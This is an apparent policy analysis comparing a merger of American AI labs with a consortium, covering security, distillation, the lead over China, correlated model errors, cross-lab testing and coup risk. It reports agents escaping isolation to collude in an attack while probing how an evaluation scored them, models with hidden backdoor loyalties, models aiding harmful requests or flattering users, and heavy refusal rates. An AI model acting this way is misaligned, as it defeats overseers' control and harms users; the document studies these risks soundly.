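| SL4 | The routine operations of leading state hacking organisations |
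| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for the lead over China. RAND thought a company could not reach SL5 without help from national security agencies.

Labs publish little about their defences, so outsiders have to infer how secure they are. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and insiders, but explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company with new methods or recruit its employees. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Anthropic's long list of internal problems and OpenAI's "security sprint" in 2026 can't be converted into a RAND level, and a company that looks harder for faults will find more of them. Still, this evidence makes it unlikely that either company could have withstood a determined attack by a major state.

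Davidson and Hadshar expected the US government to be able to provide SL4, and perhaps SL5, to between two and five projects. A commenter objected that the group is only as secure as its least secure project. Davidson and Hadshar replied that each project only needs to be secure enough, and that several could be, even if a single project would be safer. In the commenter's example, each of three labs would need a risk of at most 20.6 percent to be secure enough.

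Racing discourages strong security. At higher security levels, researchers may have to work on isolated networks, ask permission to move files and wait for someone to check new software. A lab that accepted these delays alone would lose time to its competitors. A regulator or a consortium could require the same precautions of every lab, and the government could pay for some of them. Forethought adds that companies might comply with strict standards to keep access to an enormously valuable market, but that auditors might struggle to verify compliance. A consortium with real authority over its members could therefore get much of the security benefit of a merger, but one that only pooled research would make security worse.

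### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model thousands or millions of questions, records its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it becomes a leak when a competitor does it without permission. Good security doesn't prevent such leaks, because the competitor is using a product that the lab sells.

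In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed for those of busy customers.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) from American models since late 2024. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They said teams bought premium subscriptions in bulk and reached the models through cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. They also said the extraction had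 significantly shortened the companies' development time.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. The Straits Times carried the investigation as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, but the documents in it mostly describe small models with selected skills. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the copier still needs considerable computing power.

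Some suspicious accounts belong to Chinese students and professors, who also use middlemen to reach American models they cannot buy legally. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, quotes a researcher who thinks fears of systematic copying through all these accounts are probably overblown. She also notes that Musk told a federal court that distillation was something "generally all the AI companies do". If he is right, American labs copy one another too, and each loses part of its lead over domestic competitors whenever it releases a better model.

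A consortium could make distillation harder by letting members compare suspicious accounts, which is one of the US agencies' recommendations. Suppose each lab investigates any customer who sends more than 10,000 unusual questions in a week. A copier who needs 12,000 answers could send 4,000 questions to each of three labs, and the labs would notice only if they combined their records. This kind of sharing reveals little about how a lab trains its models, so it has a better balance of benefits and risks than most joint research.

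A merged project would see all the questions without having to ask anyone. It could also keep its best models off the market, since no domestic competitor could take its customers. That would prevent copying more effectively than any detection system, but nobody else could use the models. If it instead let several companies adapt and sell its models, as in the compromise from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post, it would need to combine those companies' records, just as a consortium would.

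### How far behind China is

Published estimates of the American lead run from almost nothing to nine months. The smallest come from comparisons of test scores or ratings. Stanford University's AI Index reported in the spring of 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, which suggests it used a different measure (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that no country can keep a lead in AI for long, citing an earlier fall from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

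Percentages like these are hard to interpret. The earlier Stanford figures that Abiri cites come from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If the leader is rated 1,540 and its rival 1,500, the leader is 2.7 percent ahead. If the organisers had started the scale 1,000 points lower, the ratings would be 540 and 500, and the lead would be 8 percent. In both cases, people would prefer the leader's answers about 56 percent of the time. Differences between models are also harder to see on easy questions, which both models answer well.

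A more useful measure for a decision about pausing is how long ago American labs had a model as good as today's best Chinese one. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It also thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap.

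By July, Britain's AI Security Institute had found the opposite trend. It estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute's tests concerned cybersecurity, so the gap may differ in other fields.

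The most recent figures suggest that the American lead has grown again. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind. Epoch AI later estimated that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, gives both estimates and adds that the gap could reach nine months if American labs block distillation. At the time, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones, so part of the 18-point difference may come from the new tests rather than a change in the models.

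The best estimate of the American lead over China at the end of 2026 seems to be six or seven months, though anything from four to nine is plausible. These figures are based on released models. Anthropic's general releases are on hold, so the best American model may now be further ahead than the public can see. Chinese labs may also have unreleased models.

The lead grew without a merger of the American labs. According to Tom's Hardware, the US government tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to chips. Anthropic strengthened its defences against copying, and labs hid more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. A consortium could take part in all of these measures, though chip controls depend on the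 government.

### How the gap would change during a pause

If China's progress didn't depend on the United States, each month of an American pause would shorten the lead by a month. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If the 90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law delayed every generation of models by the full 90 days, and labs built two generations a year, the lead would shrink by six months a year.

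But Chinese labs get part of their progress from the United States, so tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gains through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in its own work. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it probably matters a great deal and is comparatively easy to reduce.

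For example, suppose the American lead is seven months and all the American labs pause for four. If Chinese labs keep up their usual pace, the lead falls to three months. Now suppose that 40 percent of their progress comes from copying new American models. With no new models to copy, they make only 2.4 months of progress during the pause, and the lead falls to 4.6 months.

The 40 percent is only an illustration. Chinese labs could also keep learning for some time from models already on sale, in which case their progress would slow less than in this example. Still, the calculation shows how a pause could reduce the lead by less than it first appears, provided that the labs stop releasing models as well as training them. Security matters most during a pause, because a thief would have four extra months to steal what was still the world's best model, and a successful theft would close the gap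 at once.

Whether the pause covered every leading American lab would matter more than whether a consortium or a merged project managed it. If one lab kept releasing better models, Chinese developers could keep copying them.

### How China might respond to a merger

The main strategic argument for a merger is that it would combine the labs' chips. Suppose three labs have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the country's frontier computing power. A merged project would have two and a half times as much as the largest lab. It would not progress two and a half times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for earlier results and the labs' chips also serve customers. Davidson and Hadshar did not know how large the gain would be. They tentatively agreed with a commenter who thought a merger was more likely to slow the United States down, through bureaucracy and poorer management.

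China's reaction could cancel the gain. The table uses illustrative figures, starting with a seven-month lead and measuring a year's progress by how many months it would take at the present pace.

| What happens after a merger | American progress | Chinese progress | Lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling speeds up the United States, and China does not react | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Pooling speeds up the United States, and China speeds up equally | 15 | 15 | 7 |
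| Bureaucracy slows the United States, and China does not react | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Bureaucracy slows the United States, and China speeds up | 11 | 15 | 3 |

China has room to speed up by merging its own labs, which it has not done. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading frontier labs with dozens of strong Chinese companies. If Beijing answered an American merger with its own, it would have more separate efforts to combine, and perhaps fewer legal obstacles. China could also try to slow the merged American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

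A better-known warning about sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would be too large to hide and China would not wait for the United States to gain permanent superiority. China could begin by spying, then secretly damage training runs, launch cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and as a last resort bomb them. Since the United States could do the same to a Chinese project, the three expect each country to deter the other from a bid for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

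Their argument is stronger against a merger than against a consortium. A government that takes over its leading labs makes its intentions plain and puts the whole programme under one command. Several companies selling products to the public look less like a bid for dominance, and disabling one of them leaves the others running. But if an American lab were close to superintelligence, China would have the same reason to sabotage it whoever owned it. This kind of deterrence also works only if each side can see roughly what the other is doing. SL5 security would protect a project's weights, but it might leave China unable to judge the project's progress and inclined to assume the worst.

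Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. They don't find these reasons entirely reassuring. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

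Most of their case is against racing to superintelligence at all. The United States might lose the race, the race might lead to a war, or the winner might lose control of what it had built. They also reject Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. The plan assumes that China would not go to war first, that the United States could make Beijing accept its safety rules, and that the American government would want to use the lead for safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors give a reason to doubt the last assumption. Rendall and colleagues quote them as saying that officials who fear losing to a rival could come to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control".

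Much depends on whether China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of it. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the first nuclear weapons, and the US government has at times let Nvidia sell China powerful chips, which would be surprising if it thought it was in a race for survival. The Reuters investigation partly supports them, because it found Beijing encouraging distillation to spread cheap AI through Chinese factories, which is a different aim from building superintelligence first. But public behaviour is poor evidence about a secret programme, and China's industrial policy would also help it race later.

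If China isn't racing yet, a merger that the United States presented as a way to beat it could prompt it to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a country may have reason to race if its opponent is certain to, but argue that each country's behaviour affects what the other does. The stated purpose of a merger or a consortium would therefore matter. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post thought that China might react differently to a project whose declared purpose was safety. The White House already presented AI as a race in the Genesis Mission's founding order.

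Several commenters suggested a single project for the whole world, which would remove the race with China. One of the two authors thought the case for combining American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for combining American ones, since a government can regulate competition between its own companies but not competition with another country. However, the same author considered an agreement between the two governments very unlikely. A joint project would also have to share its results with China, which American security measures are meant to keep out. One commenter expected spies to pass all the project's findings to secret national laboratories in its member countries, and doubted that governments would put more effort into the shared project than into their own.

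## Whether separate labs catch each other's errors

Keeping several labs brings racing and leaks, but it might also give a country a wider search for ways to make powerful AI safe, and competitors who notice faults that a developer has overlooked. A government could want only one of these benefits. A wider search needs labs that work differently, while good checking needs people who can examine a model and have no reason to hide what they find.

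### Several attempts at one problem

If each of three labs has an independent 40 percent chance of solving alignment, as in the exchange between Davidson and his critic, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 percent.

The economist Richard Nelson asked when this kind of duplication is worth its cost. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells his 1961 example, in which the US Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft but doesn't know which design will work best. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can test several prototypes at once and then finish only one, choosing a good design if it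 has found any.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

A second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because the chance that every design is poor falls from 60 to 36 percent. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the Air Force $1 million, and on that assumption the best choice was to build three prototypes at once.

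The last row of the table gives Scherer's correction to Nelson, who had not considered building one prototype, testing it and starting a second only if the first disappointed. This costs about $10 million less than building three at once but takes 19 months longer, so it is better when a month's delay costs less than about $540,000. For AI, some people count a delay as a benefit. The critic who debated Davidson wanted one project to inspect each new system before building another, which amounts to trying designs in turn. Scherer adds that the case for trying designs in turn is stronger when developers learn something from each attempt that helps with the next, and weaker when teams working at the same time can learn from one another.

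Nelson (1959) argues in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that parallel paths are most attractive when the sponsor wants a large advance, is very unsure which route is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Alignment research clearly meets the first two conditions. It meets the third as long as researchers test their methods on small models, which cost little compared with a frontier training run. But a complete frontier model is the whole system, not a prototype. If the Air Force had to finish all three fighters, it would pay an expected $270 million instead of $91 million. Separate labs are in much the same position, because each finishes and sells its own model and nobody picks one design for all of them.

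Experts often disagree about which approach is best, or agree and turn out to be wrong. According to Scherer, gaseous diffusion and centrifuges seemed the two most promising ways to enrich uranium for an atomic bomb in December 1941. Centrifuges proved unworkable at the time, and the government cancelled plans for a production plant eleven months later. An American programme that had relied only on centrifuges would have lost most of a year.

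Ellerman (2003), in *Parallel Experimentation and Evolutionary Analogies*, argues that competing teams need a common goal so that someone can compare their results, enough isolation to keep their ideas different, and a way to pass on what works. He compares this to livestock breeding, where breeders keep small herds apart until an outstanding animal appears and then breed it into the other herds. Constant crossing would erase the differences between the herds.

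Competing labs work in isolation, which keeps their approaches different, but they often keep their successes to themselves. A merged project can spread a success quickly, but its teams may become too similar. A consortium could combine the advantages of both. For example, its members could develop alignment methods separately for six months, compare them on the same tests and then share the best. Weekly meetings about unfinished work might do more harm than good, because they could make the members' approaches too similar.

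Ellerman also gives an argument for concentrating on a single attempt. The advice not to put all your eggs in one basket assumes that the chance of dropping a basket is fixed. Someone who can watch only one basket properly may be safer with one. If AI safety experts are scarce, a government could reasonably prefer that they all watch the same project.

### Several chances of disaster

The critic compared each extra project to another draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned AI systems, an image Bostrom has used for inventions in general. If each of three independent labs has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. Extra projects add risk even if no lab hurries, and racing could add more by making each system more likely to be misaligned. To bring the total back to 5 percent, each lab would have to reduce its risk to 1.7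 percent.

The critic thought a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because destroying is easier than protecting. People are easy to kill, a hostile AI could gain control by extorting a small number of them, and terrorists with few resources often succeed. So the critic thought an aligned system would not help much even if it arrived three months before a misaligned one.

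One of the first replies, apparently from Hadshar, was that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She worried more about a misaligned system with no equal than about one alongside powerful aligned systems. Davidson preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40 percent chance of solving it. If five independent projects each had that chance, two would succeed on average, and all five would fail about 8 percent of the time.

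The balance depends on whether one lab's success protects everyone from another lab's failure. Suppose each attempt has a 40 percent chance of solving alignment, a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 55 percent chance of doing neither. The labs keep trying until one of them solves the problem or causes a disaster.

| Arrangement | Disaster on the first attempt | Disaster eventually |
|---|---|---|
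| One project | 5% | 11% |
| Three labs, and a success always protects everyone | 5% | 6% |
| Three labs, and a success protects everyone half the time | 10% | 12% |
| Three labs, and a success protects nobody else | 14% | 17% |

If one lab's success always protects everyone, three labs are about as likely as one to cause a disaster on the first attempt, because when one lab fails, another often succeeds. Three labs also need fewer attempts to solve the problem, which halves the eventual risk. If a success never protects everyone, the extra labs increase the risk. On these assumptions, three labs are safer than one if a success protects everyone more than about 54 percent of the time.

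Davidson expected one good lab to outweigh one bad lab by a large margin for a few years after 2024, but thought this could easily reverse once AI became superhuman. If he is right, the best number of labs could fall as AI improves. A government that waited until then to merge the labs would be doing so when they were most powerful and had the most to lose.

### How alike the labs are

These calculations treat the labs as independent, but the labs build their models on the same basic design, the transformer, and train them on much of the same public text. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between labs. An error in a widely used method could therefore affect every lab at once.

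The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more possible answers, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance.

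Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller of two leaderboards, having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points, while making one of the two models a standard deviation more accurate raised it by more than 5. On the larger leaderboard, having the same developer added almost 7 points and the extra accuracy only about 1. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models only with models of similar ability from other developers, and also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Some of this similarity may come from the questions, because if the answer key is wrong, all the good models will seem to make the same mistake.

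A group of models is less useful as a check when its members make similar errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models grading answers was worth only about 2.2 independent judges, and that using more than five brought almost no further benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that different models' programs failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

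These results are less certain for the newest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) includes judges from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but these models are so accurate that they make few errors to compare. The paper also covers only one leading model from each company except Google. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) still warns that counting the companies behind a group of models may overstate how diverse the group is.

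Models differ more when a question has no agreed answer. Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Thinking Machines Lab created more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. For alignment, this variety may matter more than shared errors on exam questions. But models from the same company also differed, so a merger would not necessarily eliminate the variety.

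All these studies measure models' answers, not how labs make decisions. Two labs whose models make the same mistakes could still have very different safety teams, or could rely on the same faulty test. The table shows how similarity between three labs would change the earlier figures, assuming that all three get the same result in some share of cases and independent results in the rest.

| Share of cases in which all three labs get the same result | At least one solves alignment | At least one causes a disaster |
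|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 14% |
| 50% | 59% | 10% |
| 100% | 40% | 5% |

If the labs are similar, the arguments for and against having several are both weaker. Three identical labs would have the same chances of success and disaster as one, but would cost three times as much.

A reviewer catches fewer errors if it tends to overlook the same faults as the developer. If a developer overlooks 20 of the 100 faults in a model, a reviewer that independently misses a fifth of those 20 leaves 4 undiscovered. A reviewer with the same training and tests as the developer might miss half of them, leaving 10.

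### Whether a merger would narrow the search

Economic theory gives some support to the fear that a merger would reduce variety. Letina's *The road not taken* presents a model in which a merger makes companies pursue fewer kinds of research project, though it also reduces duplication. In the same model, stronger competition increases variety and reduces duplication.

A merger can also help a neglected approach. *Mergers and innovation portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2022) shows that a merger can move investment away from the most profitable project, because the merged company no longer gains by taking customers from a competitor. This may help or harm consumers, depending on which project benefits them more. For AI labs, the most profitable project is probably a more capable model, so a merger could free up money for safety research. Neither economic model includes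 a catastrophe, and a government project might not seek a profit.

The history of nuclear fusion is a disputed example of what a single large funder can do. One commenter blamed centralisation for slow progress, saying that supporters of the tokamak had won the funding by working out how its performance would improve with size and what a very large one would cost. The commenter thought there might be much better designs that nobody had discovered for lack of money.

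One participant objected that fusion had to wait for better technology. Another answered that the advances arrived at different times, while private fusion companies appeared all at once. If technology had been the only obstacle, researchers would have used each advance as it became available. For example, they could have tried ceramic superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s. The first participant replied that advances build on each other, and that many probably depended on better computers.

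Nobody in the discussion could show that a neglected design would have worked, so the claim that central funding held fusion back is unproven. The claim that it narrowed the search is more plausible, although the US government also paid for the giant laser at Livermore, which is not a tokamak. In December 2022, an experiment there became the first to release more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target containing the fuel. The laser was mainly for nuclear weapons research, so its budget was separate from that of the tokamaks. This suggests that an alternative can survive inside a government if more than one programme can fund it.

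### What outside checks have found

The clearest case of competing labs checking each other is an exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their results on the same day. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a version of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models.

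Anthropic's researchers found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. In one test, GPT-4.1 drew up a risky investment plan for a retired widow that would have roughly tripled the adviser's fees. But o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Most of the models from both companies flattered users too readily, and some eventually encouraged users' apparent delusions.

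OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were better than most of its own at putting a developer's instructions before a user's. The Claude models did worse than o3 when testers tried to talk them into breaking their rules. In tests of whether models invent facts, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

The exchange did not publicly reveal a serious fault that either developer had entirely missed. OpenAI wrote that it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found, but that some tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered less familiar situations. Bowman and colleagues said that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. Outsiders can't check what either company already knew, and both had reason to want to appear well informed.

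The tests also came late, when customers were already using the models, and Anthropic could not run tests that required reading the OpenAI models' private reasoning. Anthropic had another Claude model score the conversations, which could hide weaknesses that the two companies' models shared. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

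The exchange benefited from the labs' separation because each had developed tests that the other lacked. Bowman and colleagues say that companies often publish such work late or not at all, which can leave each with blind spots. There is less sign that rivalry helped. The two companies shared their results with each other before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and neither seems to have tried to embarrass the other. Rivalry also threatened the access that such tests need. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic restricted OpenAI's use of Claude at around the same time for violating its terms of service.

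Neither company appears to have published a second exchange in 2026. The standards body described in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* could make outside testing routine, but the companies are still preparing it.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a clearer example of a developer missing something. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

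OpenAI published its own report on the same day, so it is unclear which of these facts METR found first. But METR could give the public an account that did not come from the company responsible. To do this, METR needed access and independence, but it did not need to be a rival, and it doesn't sell a competing model. Hugging Face had an obvious reason to investigate because the attack was on its own systems.

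Embedded evaluators could find problems earlier, because they may see models before release and learn how a lab uses them internally. A competitor could hardly get the same access without learning commercial secrets. METR's researchers have worked inside Anthropic only since mid-October, and they don't appear to have published any fault that the company had missed. As far as the reports show, Anthropic itself found the more than 18,000 problems in its systems. It is therefore too early to say how well embedded evaluators work.

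Evaluators who work inside a lab are only partly independent of it. A lab that dislikes their findings could reduce their access, and evaluators who spend months with a team may start to share its assumptions. An organisation with evaluators in every lab could notice when one lab repeated another's mistake, but a fault that its methods could not detect might go unnoticed in all of them. A consortium could reduce this danger by having two organisations with different tests examine each lab, or by moving evaluators between labs.

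### Reviewers for a merged project

A merged project could create some of this variety itself. Its director could give several teams the same problem, keep them apart until they had results, and then have another team try to break the winning design. Internal reviewers could read a model's private reasoning, which Anthropic could not do with OpenAI's models in the 2025 exchange. They could also test a model before release, whereas that exchange covered only models already released. The project could also follow Nelson's strategy more closely than competing labs do, by testing many methods cheaply and training only one large model.

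The weakness is that the teams would share a director. Reviewers who delayed an important model might lose staff or promotions, and the director could bury their report. Some reviewers would therefore need an employer, a budget and a way of publishing that the project did not control. Competing companies have these, but they also have a motive to exaggerate each other's errors. Livermore mistakenly judged a Los Alamos warhead unsafe, which shows that somebody without a stake must be able to check a competitor's criticism.

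A merged project would also make independent reviewers harder to find over time. People learn to recognise problems in frontier models largely by working on those models, and after a merger only one organisation could offer that experience. Former employees could staff outside institutes for a while, but their knowledge would become outdated unless the project kept giving them access. If the labs stayed separate, they would continue to train people in different methods.

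The evidence for having several independent review groups is stronger than the evidence for having several frontier developers. Five groups examining one model might find faults that its developer missed, without adding another developer that could build a dangerous system. In a consortium, the same groups could examine every member's models, and members could contribute tests without seeing each other's training methods. However, reviewers can't provide a working alternative if the first lab's whole approach to alignment turns out to be wrong, and Davidson's case for a second developer depends on having that alternative.

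## Whether several labs limit power or share it as a cartel

A second developer gives a country an alternative if the first one's approach to alignment fails. It may also keep the first developer, or the government behind it, from becoming too powerful. Critics of the leading labs instead expect them to protect one another and keep newcomers out. Both could happen at once, since labs could be separate enough to make a coup harder and still cooperate against smaller companies.

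### How a merger would concentrate power

People who seize power illegally have always needed many helpers, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. Any of these helpers can refuse or raise the alarm. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to 90 percent.

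Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Besides AI that replaces human helpers, they worry about a small group having exclusive access to abilities such as cyberattack and weapons design, and about hidden loyalties, where someone has trained a model to secretly serve a particular person. Such a model might behave normally in every test until that person needed it, and it could pass the loyalty on to later models it helped train.

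A merger would make exclusive access easier to keep, because a merged project that held back its best model would have no competitor to lose customers to. Forethought also expects the project to become more entangled with the government, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to restrain each other.

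But competition does not always force labs to sell their best models. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models in November 2026, although its rules let its own researchers use such models after 14 days. If several labs agreed to stop releases but not internal use, they would widen the gap between the models their staff can use and those available to everyone else.

Concentrated power may also change the people who hold it. Most people behave well partly because they depend on others who could refuse to deal with them. The head of a project that no customer, supplier or competitor could hurt would have fewer reasons to listen to others, and the position would attract people who want power. Even if the head were kind, everyone else would have to rely on the head staying that way.

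A private company would still not be a good holder of such power. Forethought's note on world government considers a scenario in which the first AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The board of the project that built it would by default have the final say over how the AI behaved, and the project might be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy and disarm other countries without bloodshed. If the project were a company, its chief executive could outwit the board or start ignoring it, and company boards were not designed to govern political power. In this scenario Forethought would prefer a government-led project, ideally controlled by several democratic governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

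This is compatible with Davidson and Hadshar's preference for separate labs, because the two notes address different questions. The world-government note covers only the case in which one project overtakes everyone, and it leaves the overall choice open. Separate labs are most useful for preventing that case. If one project overtook everyone anyway, who controlled it would matter more.

### How independent the members would be

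How much protection several labs give depends on how many of them a plotter needs. The table assumes a 20 percent chance that the leaders of any one of three labs would agree to help with a coup, and the same chance for the leaders of a merged project. The last column adds a 10 percent chance that pressure from a common government sponsor wins over all three labs at once, while keeping each lab's total chance of agreeing at 20 percent.

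| Help the plotter needs | Labs decide independently | Labs share a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Any one lab | 49% | 37% |
| At least two labs | 10% | 13% |
| All three labs | 0.8% | 10% |

Three labs are safer than the merged project only if the plotter needs more than one willing lab to succeed. If the two that refuse can stop the third, the risk is well below 20 percent. If they can't, having three labs gives the plotter more chances to find a willing one. The common sponsor has the largest effect in the last row, where it makes success about twelve times as likely.

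A sponsor could pressure members by threatening to withdraw contracts, computing power or security clearances. But in early 2026 Anthropic was still able to refuse the Defense Department's contract terms publicly, even when the department suggested imposing them under the Defense Production Act. If the department had owned the lab, the disagreement would probably have stayed inside the government.

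Sharing research creates a different weakness. If all the members used the same AI system to write training code, a hidden loyalty in that system could spread to every member's models. But experts from several companies could also inspect the shared code, which would help if they had time and permission to look for hidden loyalties. Competitors with only a customer's access could easily miss a loyalty that a secret phrase activates.

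The labs also share some backers. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter AI Central, Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Google has also invested in Anthropic while competing with it. These holdings give some companies a reason to go easy on a competitor, though they don't give any one investor control of all the labs.

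The same newsletter describes Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic let members use Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search critical infrastructure for security flaws. A consortium like this can give more organisations access to an ability while one lab still decides which organisations get it.

Outside evaluators may be less independent than they look. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Such ties do not prove that anyone has softened a finding. They matter more if the same few evaluators examine every lab, because then no other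 group could notice what they leave out.

In a consortium of three labs with one sponsor, control of frontier models would therefore still be divided among three organisations, rather than held by one as in a merged project. But the sponsor alone might decide what counts as misuse.

### A lab that pulls ahead

Competitors can restrain a leading lab only while their own systems are roughly comparable, and recursive self-improvement could put the leader too far ahead. Forethought thinks the size of the lead would depend on how fast AI improves, how long that pace lasts, and how much of the improvement the lab can achieve without outsiders. If each new generation needs more chips, the companies that make and house them can refuse to supply a lab that is misusing its models. If better algorithms on the lab's existing chips are enough, suppliers have much less influence.

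Davidson and Hadshar's weight-sharing rule would let competitors buy models trained with a tenth of the leader's effective computing power. This limits the leader's advantage in capability rather than in time. While the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, competitors can always buy a model about a year behind. If automated research makes that growth ten times as fast, that model is only about five weeks behind.

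Five weeks may still be too long if a tenfold advantage is enough to take over. Competitors would also need chips to run the model they had bought. A leader with five times as many chips could run five times as many copies, on top of having the better model. Buyers would also get any loyalty hidden in the leader's weights, though they could examine the weights far more thoroughly than a model they accessed over the internet.

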